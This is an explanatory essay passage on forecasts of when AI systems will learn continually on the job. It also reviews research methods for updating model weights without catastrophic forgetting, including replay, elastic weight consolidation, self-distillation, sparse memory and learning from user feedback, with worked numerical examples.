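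Knoche's conditions are fairly concrete. A separate market, Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, requires a conceptual advance that people widely accept as legitimate, so resolving it takes much more judgement.

### Seven answers from safety researchers

In 2026 a group writing a series of essays on continual learning surveyed AI safety researchers. Ten replied, but one asked the group not to publish their answers and four others stayed anonymous. The five who gave their names were Nikola Jurkovic of METR, which measures what AI systems can do; Alex Mallen and Anders Cairns Woodruff of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation where Woodruff was a fellow while an undergraduate; and Ryan Faulkner and Evgenii Opryshko, doctoral students at the University of Toronto.

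One survey question was how likely continual-learning agents were to be widespread within three years. The survey defined an effective continual learner as an agent that updates persistently while in use, learns new abilities efficiently from those updates, and doesn't catastrophically forget old ones. This standard is stricter than the Manifold market's because it covers how well the agent learns as well as whether it learns.

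Five of the seven respondents put the chance below 50%, including three who put it below 30%, so the middle answer was from 30% to just under 50%. If the yearly chance is constant, that implies a median date three to six years after the survey, or roughly 2029 to 2032.

That range is close to the gap between Kokotajlo and Patel, but it isn't a consensus, because the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. If one person said 10% and another said 80%, then at constant rates the first would expect to wait about 20 years and the second about 15 months. One respondent wrote that it would take 10 to 15 years, and another thought the definition was too loose to support any prediction.

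The most useful answer came from someone who gave 40% and explained why it wasn't higher. They would have said 65% if the question had also counted working prototypes that weren't widely used because of cost, reliability or security. If the chance per year is constant, 65% within three years implies a median wait of about two years, and 40% implies about four. So this person apparently expects about two years between a working system and wide use. Forecasts of a research result and of a product could differ by that much even if the forecasters agree about the science.

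Respondents also interpreted the definition differently. Two thought it required changes to a model's weights, which would exclude a model that writes reusable skills for itself. Another suggested that continual learning might be much closer than the essays assumed, because agents inside AI companies may already share a lot through codebases and skill files.

The group called the survey "fairly low-effort" and said it would have liked more respondents and more established experts. Even if the seven respondents were a random sample of safety researchers, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would answer below 50% would run from about 29% to 96%. They weren't a random sample, and studying the risks of AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting when a training method will work. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the date, though it is decent evidence that informed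 people disagree.

### What the large panels forecast instead

Larger panels would help with the sample size, but their best-known forecasts are about AI in general. One example is LEAP, a panel of experts and high-performing forecasters who answer questions in repeated waves. Its recent waves covered robotics, the economy, security and geopolitics, and AI research and development. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that in the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, members expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier. That could be partly because they expect models to learn on the job sooner, but a forecast of AI's impact can't separate this from other causes, such as cheaper chips or better coding agents.

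Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a similar limitation. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update reported that the Metaculus median for AGI was February 2033 as of 4 September 2026. If a forecaster's idea of AGI includes learning a job as a person does, that date is a rough upper limit on when models will be able to do so, because AGI would require that ability. We can't infer from the date how much earlier the ability will come. The date isn't an upper limit if a model with fixed weights and good notes could meet the forecaster's definition of AGI.

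The AI Impacts survey of AI researchers in 2023 is harder to use. Its median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is odd. The answers also changed a lot depending on whether researchers gave the probability of an event by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites this as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about forecasting AGI. Inferring a date for continual learning from either median would be unwise, since they are so far apart for nearly the same thing.

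### How the AI Futures Model gets its dates

The AI Futures Project built its own model partly because experts disagree. The most relevant output here is the predicted date of automated coding, which Kokotajlo expects to speed up the rest of AI research.

The model's central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a developer trains with four times as much computing power, and better algorithms get the same result from half the computation, effective compute rises eightfold. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would need, and the model calculates when the leading company will reach that amount.

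The model also includes a feedback loop in which AI takes over more of the coding, so researchers can run experiments sooner, which improves the software and raises effective compute faster. Later stages cover research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The project runs the calculation many times with different plausible values for the inputs. The median is the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone.

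Only some of the inputs come from data, and the project describes the rest as intuitive guesses. The project first estimated the requirement for automated coding from METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of coding task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. The forecaster extends the trend in time horizons and decides how long a horizon would be enough for AI to replace a company's programmers.

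In December 2025 the project's new model gave a much later date than its previous one. With inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, the median date for a superhuman coder, a similar but slightly stronger milestone, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before full automation, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Another year came from accounting for the computing power that experiments need. The project said that its changes to the model had shifted its views more than new evidence about AI had.

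Three months later the dates moved back towards the present. Lifland's median for automated coding went from early 2032 to mid-2030, alongside Kokotajlo's move from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project had added results from new models and concluded that time horizons were doubling faster than it had thought. Kokotajlo now put the doubling time at 4 months, down from 5.5. He also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a simple exponential trend, a threefold cut saves

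log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings

or a little over six months at four months per doubling. The real model is more complicated, but perhaps a third of Kokotajlo's revision came from lowering the bar. That may have been reasonable. It was still a judgement about what counts as enough, rather than a measurement of how fast AI was improving.

In August the AI Futures Project added two more ways of setting the requirement, one from AI companies' revenue and the other from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It prefers uplift, which has a simple version that anyone can check. If u is the uplift today, d is the doubling time of u − 1, and U is the uplift at which AI could replace the programmers, the wait is

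T = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians were u = 2, d = 5 months and U = 20, which gives 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months, or May 2028.

The result depends heavily on u, which is hard to measure. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about 4 in an April 2026 survey, but people may well overestimate how much a tool helps them. With the other two numbers unchanged, a u of 1.2 puts automated coding in May 2029 and a u of 4 puts it in September 2027, so disagreement about how much AI helps today shifts the forecast by 20 months.

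The full model is more optimistic than the simple formula because its uplift grows faster as AI does more of the work. According to figures that a reader copied from the project's forecast site, Kokotajlo's uplift-based median was October 2027. The model gave an 80% chance of a date between November 2026 and May 2031.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is some reassurance, but the same people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. The makers of the shared model also still disagree. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's site, Lifland wrote that he thought the biggest difference between his and Kokotajlo's views, outside the model's inputs, was a "pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents was heading.

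The August update moved the overall dates only slightly earlier, and the AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines update by 24 November. It also clarified that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They do not allow for a government slowing development, so anyone who expects that would need a later date.

### Where continual learning fits in the model

The model has no separate term for continual learning, so its effect is captured only through the trend. If a lack of continual learning prevents agents from handling long projects, growth in time horizons or uplift should eventually slow. If companies find ways around the problem, the trend will continue.

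This method is a sensible way to forecast coding ability, because it doesn't much matter there whether an agent succeeds through its weights or its notes. It is much less useful for forecasting learning on the job, because an agent could get very good at long tasks and still do no better on its hundredth task for an employer than on its first.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that most supposed limits of current AI hadn't impressed him, but that continual learning and data efficiency were especially plausible ones. He wouldn't have been very surprised if AI had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level on either. He also thought human-level continual learning might be only a few years away, and concluded, "I just don't know."

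He doubted, however, that AI research needs it to speed up. A company could instead pool what all its agents learn, update the weights regularly, give agents large collections of files to work from, and quickly build new training environments when they struggle. Six people in the safety survey disagreed about how likely it was that the first transformative AIs, able to do most of the world's paid work, would be continual learners. Four put the chance above 50%, including three who put it above 70%, and the other two put it at 50% or lower.

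If Kokotajlo is right, the model can leave out continual learning and still get a roughly correct date for automated coding. If he is wrong, progress could slow just when agents start to need months of experience with one company's code. Lifland added about a year and a half to the model's December date by hand, mainly to account for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. That adjustment might cover such a slowdown, but he did not calculate it for that purpose.

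Replying to a reader of the AI Futures Project's December post, Kokotajlo guessed that continual learning would be mostly solved by "Jan 2029 or 2030", shortly before AGI. He called this very uncertain, and the date didn't come from the project's model. At the time, his median for automated coding was late 2029. That would leave automated researchers little or no time to make the discovery, although in June 2025 he had expected them to be the reason it came early. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because medians for two uncertain events don't have to fit a single sequence of events. But if continual learning doesn't have to wait for automated coding, the project's later revisions to its coding dates are a poor guide to when continual learning will arrive.

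## Storing new experience in the weights without losing old skills

A better guide is how well current methods for changing a model's weights work. Ordinary training can add a new fact or habit to a model quite easily, but doing this hundreds of times without damaging the model's existing skills is much harder. Researchers have made real progress on this problem since 2025, but they have mostly tested small models over short sequences of updates.

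### How one training step does the damage

Imagine a tiny network that decides how many seconds of silence the video editor leaves after a sentence. It has two inputs and two weights:

pause = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The first input, x₁, is 1 for every clip. The second, x₂, is 1 for interviews and 0 for comedy. Both weights start at 1, so the network leaves a 2-second pause in interviews, as the channel owner wants. It leaves a 1-second pause in comedy, where the owner wants none.

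Now suppose the network is trained on comedy alone. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is the error times that weight's input. The error is 1 second, so the gradient is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. With a learning rate of 0.5, w₁ falls from 1 to 0.5 and w₂ doesn't change. The comedy pause improves from 1 second to 0.5, but the interview pause drops from 2 seconds to 1.5, even though the batch contained no interviews. After many more steps, w₁ is practically zero, so the comedy pause is right but interviews get only half the pause they need.

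Setting w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 2 solves both tasks perfectly. But x₂ is zero in every comedy clip, so training on comedy never changes w₂ and can't reach this solution.

In this network, the damage to the old task follows an exact rule:

change in old output = −η × (new error) × (x_old · x_new)

The dot means multiplying the two sets of inputs item by item and adding the results. Here (1, 1) · (1, 0) = 1, so the interview pause changes by −0.5 × 1 × 1 = −0.5 seconds. If the two kinds of clip had no inputs in common, the product would be zero and the interview pause would not change. Real networks are more complicated, but much the same rule holds for small steps, with gradients in place of the inputs, so a model forgets when the old and new tasks depend on the same weights.

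### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. If every batch in the example has one interview and one comedy clip, the interview error raises w₂ as w₁ falls, and the weights settle at 0 and 2. Replay is hard to beat. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes a very simple method, GDumb, that relied on a store of old examples and outperformed many sophisticated methods. It also reports that replay works for language models of up to 10 billion weights. Replaying a small fraction of the old data, and raising the learning rate before lowering it again, matched the results of retraining on all the data.

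That is one reason periodic retraining works. But replay requires keeping the old data, which privacy rules may forbid, and the amount to rehearse grows as the model learns more.

Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, does without the old data. It estimates how much each weight matters to the old task and adds a penalty for moving the important ones:

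L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, and θᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on the old task. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, estimated from how much the model's answers on the old task change when the weight changes. λ sets how strongly the penalty protects the old task. The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, pulling it back toward its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights.

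In the editing example, interviews depend equally on both weights, so F is 1 for each. With λ also at 1, the total loss is lowest when w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 1. Comedy then gets half a second of silence instead of none, and interviews get 1.5 seconds instead of 2. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it grows when w₂ rises, even if the rise would exactly make up for a fall in w₁. A version that kept track of every pair of weights would find the perfect solution here, but a model with a trillion weights has about 5 × 10²³ pairs, far too many to store.

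### Networks that stop learning

After long training on one task after another, a network may also become worse at learning anything new, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity.

Scienceline's *AI can't learn forever* (2025) reports an experiment in which Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues at the University of Alberta kept training a network to recognise new types of object in pictures. Its accuracy fell from around 85% at first to around 60% by the 5,000th type. Dohare said the team was unsure of the root causes.

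Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to ordinary training. The algorithm tracks how useful each neuron is to the network and occasionally resets a few of the least useful ones to new starting values, so the network always has some neurons ready to learn. Sutton was one of Dohare's co-authors, and his plan to keep adding random units, described earlier, develops the same idea. Clare Lyle of Google DeepMind told Scienceline that "the jury's still out" on whether the method works in larger models.

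Large models may not yet need a special remedy for loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn new things. Andrew Lampinen points out in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that two common techniques substantially reduce this loss. Layer normalisation keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale, and weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Many language models already use both. Some researchers also think the loss comes partly from switching tasks abruptly, which happens less in ordinary life. A company can avoid the problem for a while by going back to a fresh copy of the model, so it matters most to people like Sutton, who want one network to keep learning for years.

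### Whether large models still forget

Lampinen makes a similar argument about forgetting. He thinks researchers spent a long time studying the wrong networks, which were small, sometimes only a few layers deep, and had to learn many tasks. Developers now take a large language model through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with very different data at each stage. He argues that this wouldn't work if each stage wiped out what the model had learned in the one before.

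The overlap rule suggests why larger networks might forget less. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 10% for 100 dimensions and 1% for 10,000. Skills aren't random directions, but Lampinen cites work in which wider networks had less overlap between the gradients of different tasks and forgot less. Pretrained models also forget less than models trained from scratch, and the advantage grows with model size. In several studies, the network still contained the old knowledge, and retraining the last layers was enough to restore a lost skill.

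Sources disagree about how a model's size affects forgetting. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) found that forgetting can still be severe in pretrained models with billions of weights.

Researchers trained a version of the open model Qwen3 with 4 billion weights on 20 invented facts, such as that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They took the facts one at a time, training a new adapter for each and merging it into the model before starting the next. Then they asked the model about the first 19 facts. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when the training for each fact had only repeated the same statement, and 46% when the training had used 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions and consequences.

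In another experiment, the researchers varied the training for one early fact independently of the training for ten later ones. Using varied examples for the later facts raised the model's accuracy on questions about the early fact by about 38 percentage points. Using them for the early fact itself made no clear difference. How well an AI video editor remembers January's corrections might therefore depend less on how well it learned them than on how repetitive February's corrections were.

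The model's general abilities also declined. Even with varied examples, training it on just 20 facts lowered its average score on a short test of maths, general knowledge and following format instructions from 81.0% to 62.3%.

O'Neill and colleagues found some support for Lampinen's view that forgotten knowledge often survives. They looked at repeated-statement facts about which the model now got every question wrong. Learning such a fact had originally made the model rate the statement as more likely, and typically 69% of that increase remained. Most of the wrong answers contained something from a later fact. So the model seemed to have kept a trace of the old fact while the questions brought up a newer one. But the researchers didn't show that anyone could recover the old answers.

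Lampinen and O'Neill can both be right, because a company's training stages use enormous, varied batches and often replay earlier data, while O'Neill's updates used one narrow fact at a time. A customer's corrections look much more like O'Neill's updates. The largest model in O'Neill's study had 8 billion weights, and models with a trillion may well do better.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

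How much a model forgets depends on the training method as well as the data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier skills.

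The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) ln[π₀(y) / π(y)]

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π(y) is the probability after training. The result is zero if the probabilities are unchanged. It becomes large when the model has nearly stopped giving answers it used to give often.

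Suppose the video editor can make a bad cut, a tight cut or a loose cut, and the tight and loose cuts are equally acceptable.

| | Bad | Tight | Loose | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 4% | 72% | 24% | 1.27 |
| After imitating an expert who cuts loosely | 4% | 1% | 95% | 2.42 |

Both trained models make acceptable cuts 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts and makes the acceptable ones more common, so tight cuts remain three times as common as loose ones. Imitation also copies the expert's habit, which in this case doesn't improve quality and moves the model almost twice as far from where it started.

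In a small image-recognition experiment, KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. A measure of how far the important weights had moved, which is roughly what elastic weight consolidation penalises, accounted for 58%. In language models, KL accounted for 71%. In the image experiment, the researchers could also work out which correct labels would change the network's behaviour least, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The benefit therefore comes from staying close to the old behaviour, and reinforcement learning is one way to do that.

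This should help Composer, which Cursor updates by reinforcement learning, more than it helps the channel owner. If the owner dislikes tight cuts, even reinforcement learning has to move the model to loose ones. The advantage should be greatest for skills with many right answers, such as programming, and smaller for one person's taste. The researchers say they don't know whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

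Reinforcement learning also requires reliable rewards. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found that it was the best method for keeping up with changing facts, but that it was sensitive to noise in the rewards.

### Teaching a model with its own context

If the owner supplies a corrected cut instead of a score, a model can learn from that while still practising on its own attempts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, do this with two copies of one model. The teacher gets the task and the corrected example. The student gets only the task and makes its own attempt. At each token of that attempt, the algorithm compares the two copies' probabilities for what should come next, and adjusts the student's weights to bring it closer to the teacher:

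L(θ) = KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c))

The task is x and the corrected example is c. If training succeeds, the student can do the task without seeing the example, which the teacher needed. This is close to what Karpathy called for in his account of memory, because it moves something useful from the context window into the weights.

The method relies on a good teacher. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of a set of tool-use problems on its own and 100% as the teacher, with the examples in its context. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was also only about half that of a model fine-tuned on the same examples.

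Shenfeld and colleagues then taught one model science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence. The model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning it began to lose each skill when training moved on to the next.

In a separate test, they trained models on articles about natural disasters in 2025. Models trained with self-distillation got 89% of questions completely right, compared with 80% for fine-tuned models. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%, so the self-distilled model could use the new facts as well as recite them.

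Self-distillation also did better relative to ordinary fine-tuning as models got larger, at least on the science questions. It did worse at 3 billion weights, 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. Larger models learn more from their context, so they make better teachers. The trend is encouraging, but three sizes on one task aren't enough to predict what happens at a trillion weights.

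The method took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. Some forgetting remained, and the method worked poorly when the model had to change its behaviour fundamentally, such as by starting to reason step by step. Student models also sometimes picked up phrases like "Based on the text" when there was no text. The researchers used expert examples and left noisy ones, including ordinary user conversations, for future work. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method in which the teacher receives feedback, such as error messages, instead of an expert's answer. That could suit ordinary work better.

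In O'Neill's experiment, a model trained with a similar form of self-distillation retained 27% to 31% of the early facts, depending on the version, while one given plain fine-tuning on varied examples retained 46%. So self-distillation doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. The model, with 4 billion weights, may have been too weak a teacher, or the method may be badly suited to isolated facts that contradict common knowledge.

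### Changing only a few memory slots

Another approach is to leave nearly all the weights unchanged. Jessy Lin of Engram worked on one version with researchers at Meta, described in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025). They used a model with 1.3 billion weights in which a large memory replaces one of the middle layers. The memory has a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers, and the model reads only a tiny fraction of the slots for any one token.

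Updating every slot that the model reads would still cause forgetting, because some slots help with grammar or other things that all text needs. The method therefore scores each slot with a formula borrowed from search engines:

score = (share of this batch's reads) × ln[(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

B is the number of batches in a sample of general text, here 1,000, and b is the number of those in which the model read the slot. A slot that gets 0.1% of the reads in the new batch and was read in 10 of the 1,000 general batches scores 0.001 × ln(1,001/11) ≈ 0.0045. A slot that was read in every general batch scores zero, even if it gets twice as many reads in the new batch. Training then changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

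Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and tested it on a different set of general questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA adapters and 11% with sparse memory, although it learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods. The LoRA result matters because adapters are the usual proposal for updating a model for each customer. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, but it can still change every answer while it is switched on.

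The comparison was slightly uneven. The sparse method used a simpler optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes) because that reduced forgetting further. When all three methods used the same optimiser, the sparse method still led to the least forgetting.

The test covered only facts, which a product can already look up in a database. Lin and colleagues hope the method will extend to skills such as coding, where looking things up is less useful, but they haven't shown that yet. Capacity could also become a problem. If each fact changes 500 slots, 10,000 facts would require five million changes in a memory of a million slots, so later facts would have to reuse slots that held earlier ones.

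The original method needed a model designed around this memory. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) instead added memory layers to existing pretrained models and again found little forgetting. With full fine-tuning, the models learned less and their mathematical reasoning became much worse.

### Letting the model write its own lessons

O'Neill's results show how much depends on the wording of the training examples. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write better examples. Their system, SEAL, has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a list of its implications, and trains an adapter on the passage and the list. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning rewards the lists that led to the best answers, so the model learns to write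 lists that are better to train on.

Training a 7-billion-weight model on the passage alone raised its accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Adding notes the model wrote before any rounds of the outer loop raised accuracy to 39.7%, and adding notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, raised it to 46.3%. After two rounds of the outer loop, the smaller model's own notes raised it to 47.0%.

SEAL can also choose training settings. On a small set of visual puzzles, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before outer-loop training. But the researchers had kept only puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, so the results don't measure general puzzle-solving.

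SEAL helps a model learn from a new passage but does little to preserve what it learned from earlier ones. When Zweiger and colleagues applied edits in sequence, performance on earlier passages gradually declined, though it didn't collapse. Judging each set of notes requires training and testing a model, which took 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds with 50 passages and five sets of notes per passage come to 500 trials, or about four to six hours if they run one after another. Every passage also came with questions and answers, which a channel owner's corrections don't.

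The system is "self-adapting" in a fairly narrow sense. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that the model chooses the training data and some settings, but a fixed procedure still updates the weights.

### Weights that change while the model reads

Google's Titans design builds test-time training, in which some weights change during use, into the network itself. *Titans* (2025) pairs a standard attention mechanism, which handles recent text, with a small memory network that keeps training as it reads. Leaving out a term for the momentum of recent changes, the update is

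Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

M stands for the memory network's weights and xₜ for the latest piece of text. The loss ℓ measures how badly the memory recalls what it should associate with that text. Surprising text produces a large gradient and therefore a large change, while α makes old material fade. The system can handle more than two million tokens because the memory stays the same size however much text the system processes.

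This is learning in the weights, but it usually doesn't last. *ATLAS* (2025), by some of the same researchers, calls it "test time memorization" because typically nothing carries over once the memory is cleared. The video editor would handle a long Friday better but still start from scratch on Monday. Outsiders also had trouble checking the results because, according to *Titans Revisited* (2025), the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

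*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard language model as learning at two speeds. Attention adapts to every token, while the layers that hold long-term knowledge never change after training. The paper's HOPE model adds intermediate speeds through a chain of memory blocks that update at different intervals. For example, one block might update every 500 tokens and another every 2,000. When the faster block overwrites something, the slower one may still hold it and help to restore it.

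The researchers converted Llama 3 models with about 3 and 8 billion weights to this design and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models did better than elastic weight consolidation and ordinary in-context learning at sorting text into categories that were introduced in stages, with up to 150 categories in one test.

The models also had to learn to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in their input. Ordinary in-context learning got much worse when it had to handle both languages. A version with three extra levels of memory did almost as well on both as ordinary in-context learning had done on each separately.

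HOPE was weaker than a standard transformer at finding exact details in long texts. In one test that required models to keep several items apart in a 16,000-token text, a standard transformer scored 61.4% and a HOPE model without standard attention scored 14.8%. A HOPE model with standard attention scored 60.8%, so a practical system would probably add the new memory to a transformer instead of replacing it.

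Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea behind Nested Learning already existed and that such methods are "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still have to give the model neatly prepared data. In Liu's view, a system that learned as people do would collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and then add what it learned without overwriting what it already knew. Google didn't test whether HOPE could pick up new skills in real settings. When an investor asked Behrouz how far the work went towards continual learning, he said it might be enough, "but I doubt that".

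Liu's criticism applies less to self-distillation, which taught one model three new skills. But the model also learned those skills from prepared datasets with expert answers. None of these projects put a model in a job and let it work out what to learn.

### How far the tests go

The experiments used much smaller models than the leading ones, which have more than a trillion weights. They also covered much less time than Patel's test of the video editor, which lasts six months.

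| Work | Largest model in the test | What it learned in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1.3 billion weights | 1,000 facts |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 8 billion | 20 facts |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 7 billion (14 billion on a single task) | 3 skills |
| Behrouz and colleagues | 8 billion | 2 languages, or up to 150 categories |

A short sequence of updates can hide a serious problem, because small losses compound. If each update destroys a fraction r of the model's old ability, the share left after n updates is (1 − r)ⁿ. The fall from 81.0% to 62.3% in O'Neill's experiment is a loss of about 1.3% per fact. At that rate, 26 weekly updates would leave 71% of the original score, and 130 updates, one for each working day in six months, would leave 18%, unless the losses levelled off. To keep 95% after 130 updates, the model could lose only 0.04% each time. A benchmark with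 1,000 questions has a margin of error of a couple of points, so a test after a single update would not detect a loss that small.

A model's weights can also run out of room for new learning. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) studied a method that lets each weight move only within a small fixed range. After four updates of 500 facts each, the model retained 31% of its original recall of the first set. Each update left about 82.5% of the remaining room, so twelve updates would use up about 90% of the original room (1 − 0.825¹² ≈ 0.90), which would take three months at one update a week. Methods without such strict limits should last longer, but finding out how much longer would require running them for months.

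For a single customer, the provider could avoid much of this fairly simply by keeping all the owner's corrections and training a new adapter on the full set every week, always starting from the same untouched base model. Damage from one week then couldn't carry over into the next. Replay takes a lot of compute when a model has to rehearse everything it has ever learned, but 500 corrections are very little data. The editor's knowledge would build up even though each adapter replaced the last, and this might or might not satisfy the fifth condition of the Manifold market. Doing this for every customer would add costs, and a badly trained adapter could still make the editor worse for a week.

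Forgetting is therefore not a strong reason to expect that updating models separately for each customer will take until the 2030s. Composer already shows that frequent updates to a shared model can work with enough data and testing. According to Transformer, Karpathy said the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning. For storage, the work since 2025 fits that optimism reasonably well.

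The experiments in the table mostly measured how much a model kept, so they are limited evidence about human-level learning on the job. A model could keep everything it was taught and still learn its 400th lesson as slowly as its first. Lampinen thinks the largest remaining gap is in positive transfer, where learning one thing makes the next easier. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts picks up another one faster and may understand the old ones better as a result. A human editor who has absorbed 400 corrections should likewise need fewer examples to learn the owner's next preference.

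## Getting a learning signal from ordinary work

Before a model can store a lesson, a person or system has to identify it. Suppose the channel owner publishes a video without comment. They may have liked every cut, or disliked several and been too busy to complain. If the system counts every cut as a success, it will train the AI video editor to repeat the ones the owner disliked, and a better way of storing lessons will only make those mistakes last longer.

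Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, measured how much this matters. A language model with 0.6 billion weights shopped in a simulated online store, attempting 30 tasks a day. Each night the system trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the store's own score was used to judge the attempts, the model's average result on separate test tasks rose from 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, its average reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. Another five models judged their own attempts for a year with the help of the customer's comments, and finished at an average of 5, well below where they had started.

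Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, including some that protected earlier learning, and the self-judging models declined with all of them. So the main problem was probably that the models were learning from the wrong attempts, not that they were forgetting what they had learned earlier.

### From a reaction to a weight update

The simplest signal is whether a user accepts a suggestion. With Cursor's completion model, Tab, a programmer does this by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the scoring with an example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is q, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

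0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) = q − 0.25

This is positive only when q is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will make no suggestion when it is less confident than that. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on things like the suggestion's length.

The reward then changes the weights through a policy gradient, a version of the update rule from the first section:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η r ∇ log π(a | s)

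Here s is the situation, a is the model's action, π(a | s) is the probability the model gave that action, and r is the reward. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose one weight controls whether the model shows a suggestion, and the chance that it does is currently 50%. With a learning rate of 1 and a standard formula for turning the weight into a probability, one acceptance would raise that chance to 59%, while one rejection would instead lower it to 47%.

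A user's edit shows what the model should have done, which a reward does not. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent Cloud uses such edits to train its programming assistant, CodeBuddy. When the system makes a suggestion, it records the code immediately before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, it takes whatever is now between those two pieces of code as the right answer. A second language model trims this to a sensible length, and further checks remove things like passwords and broken code. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to produce the corrected text. Some examples have an empty answer, which teaches the model when to suggest nothing.

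Programmers also write automatic tests, which can provide a signal without a user. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one type of practice task in which an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The model gets a reward if the program's tests pass. Tests are easy to run thousands of times, but they only cover the behavior that somebody thought to check.

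Explicit ratings, such as a thumbs-up, are easier to interpret than silence. A developer can train on them directly, or train a second model to predict them and use its predictions as rewards. But people rarely give ratings. In Kongsilp's shop, one judge accepted only clear praise. It never accepted a failure, but it found at most seven lessons per model in two weeks. Three of the five models still reached scores of 54 to 61, while the other two stayed close to their starting scores.

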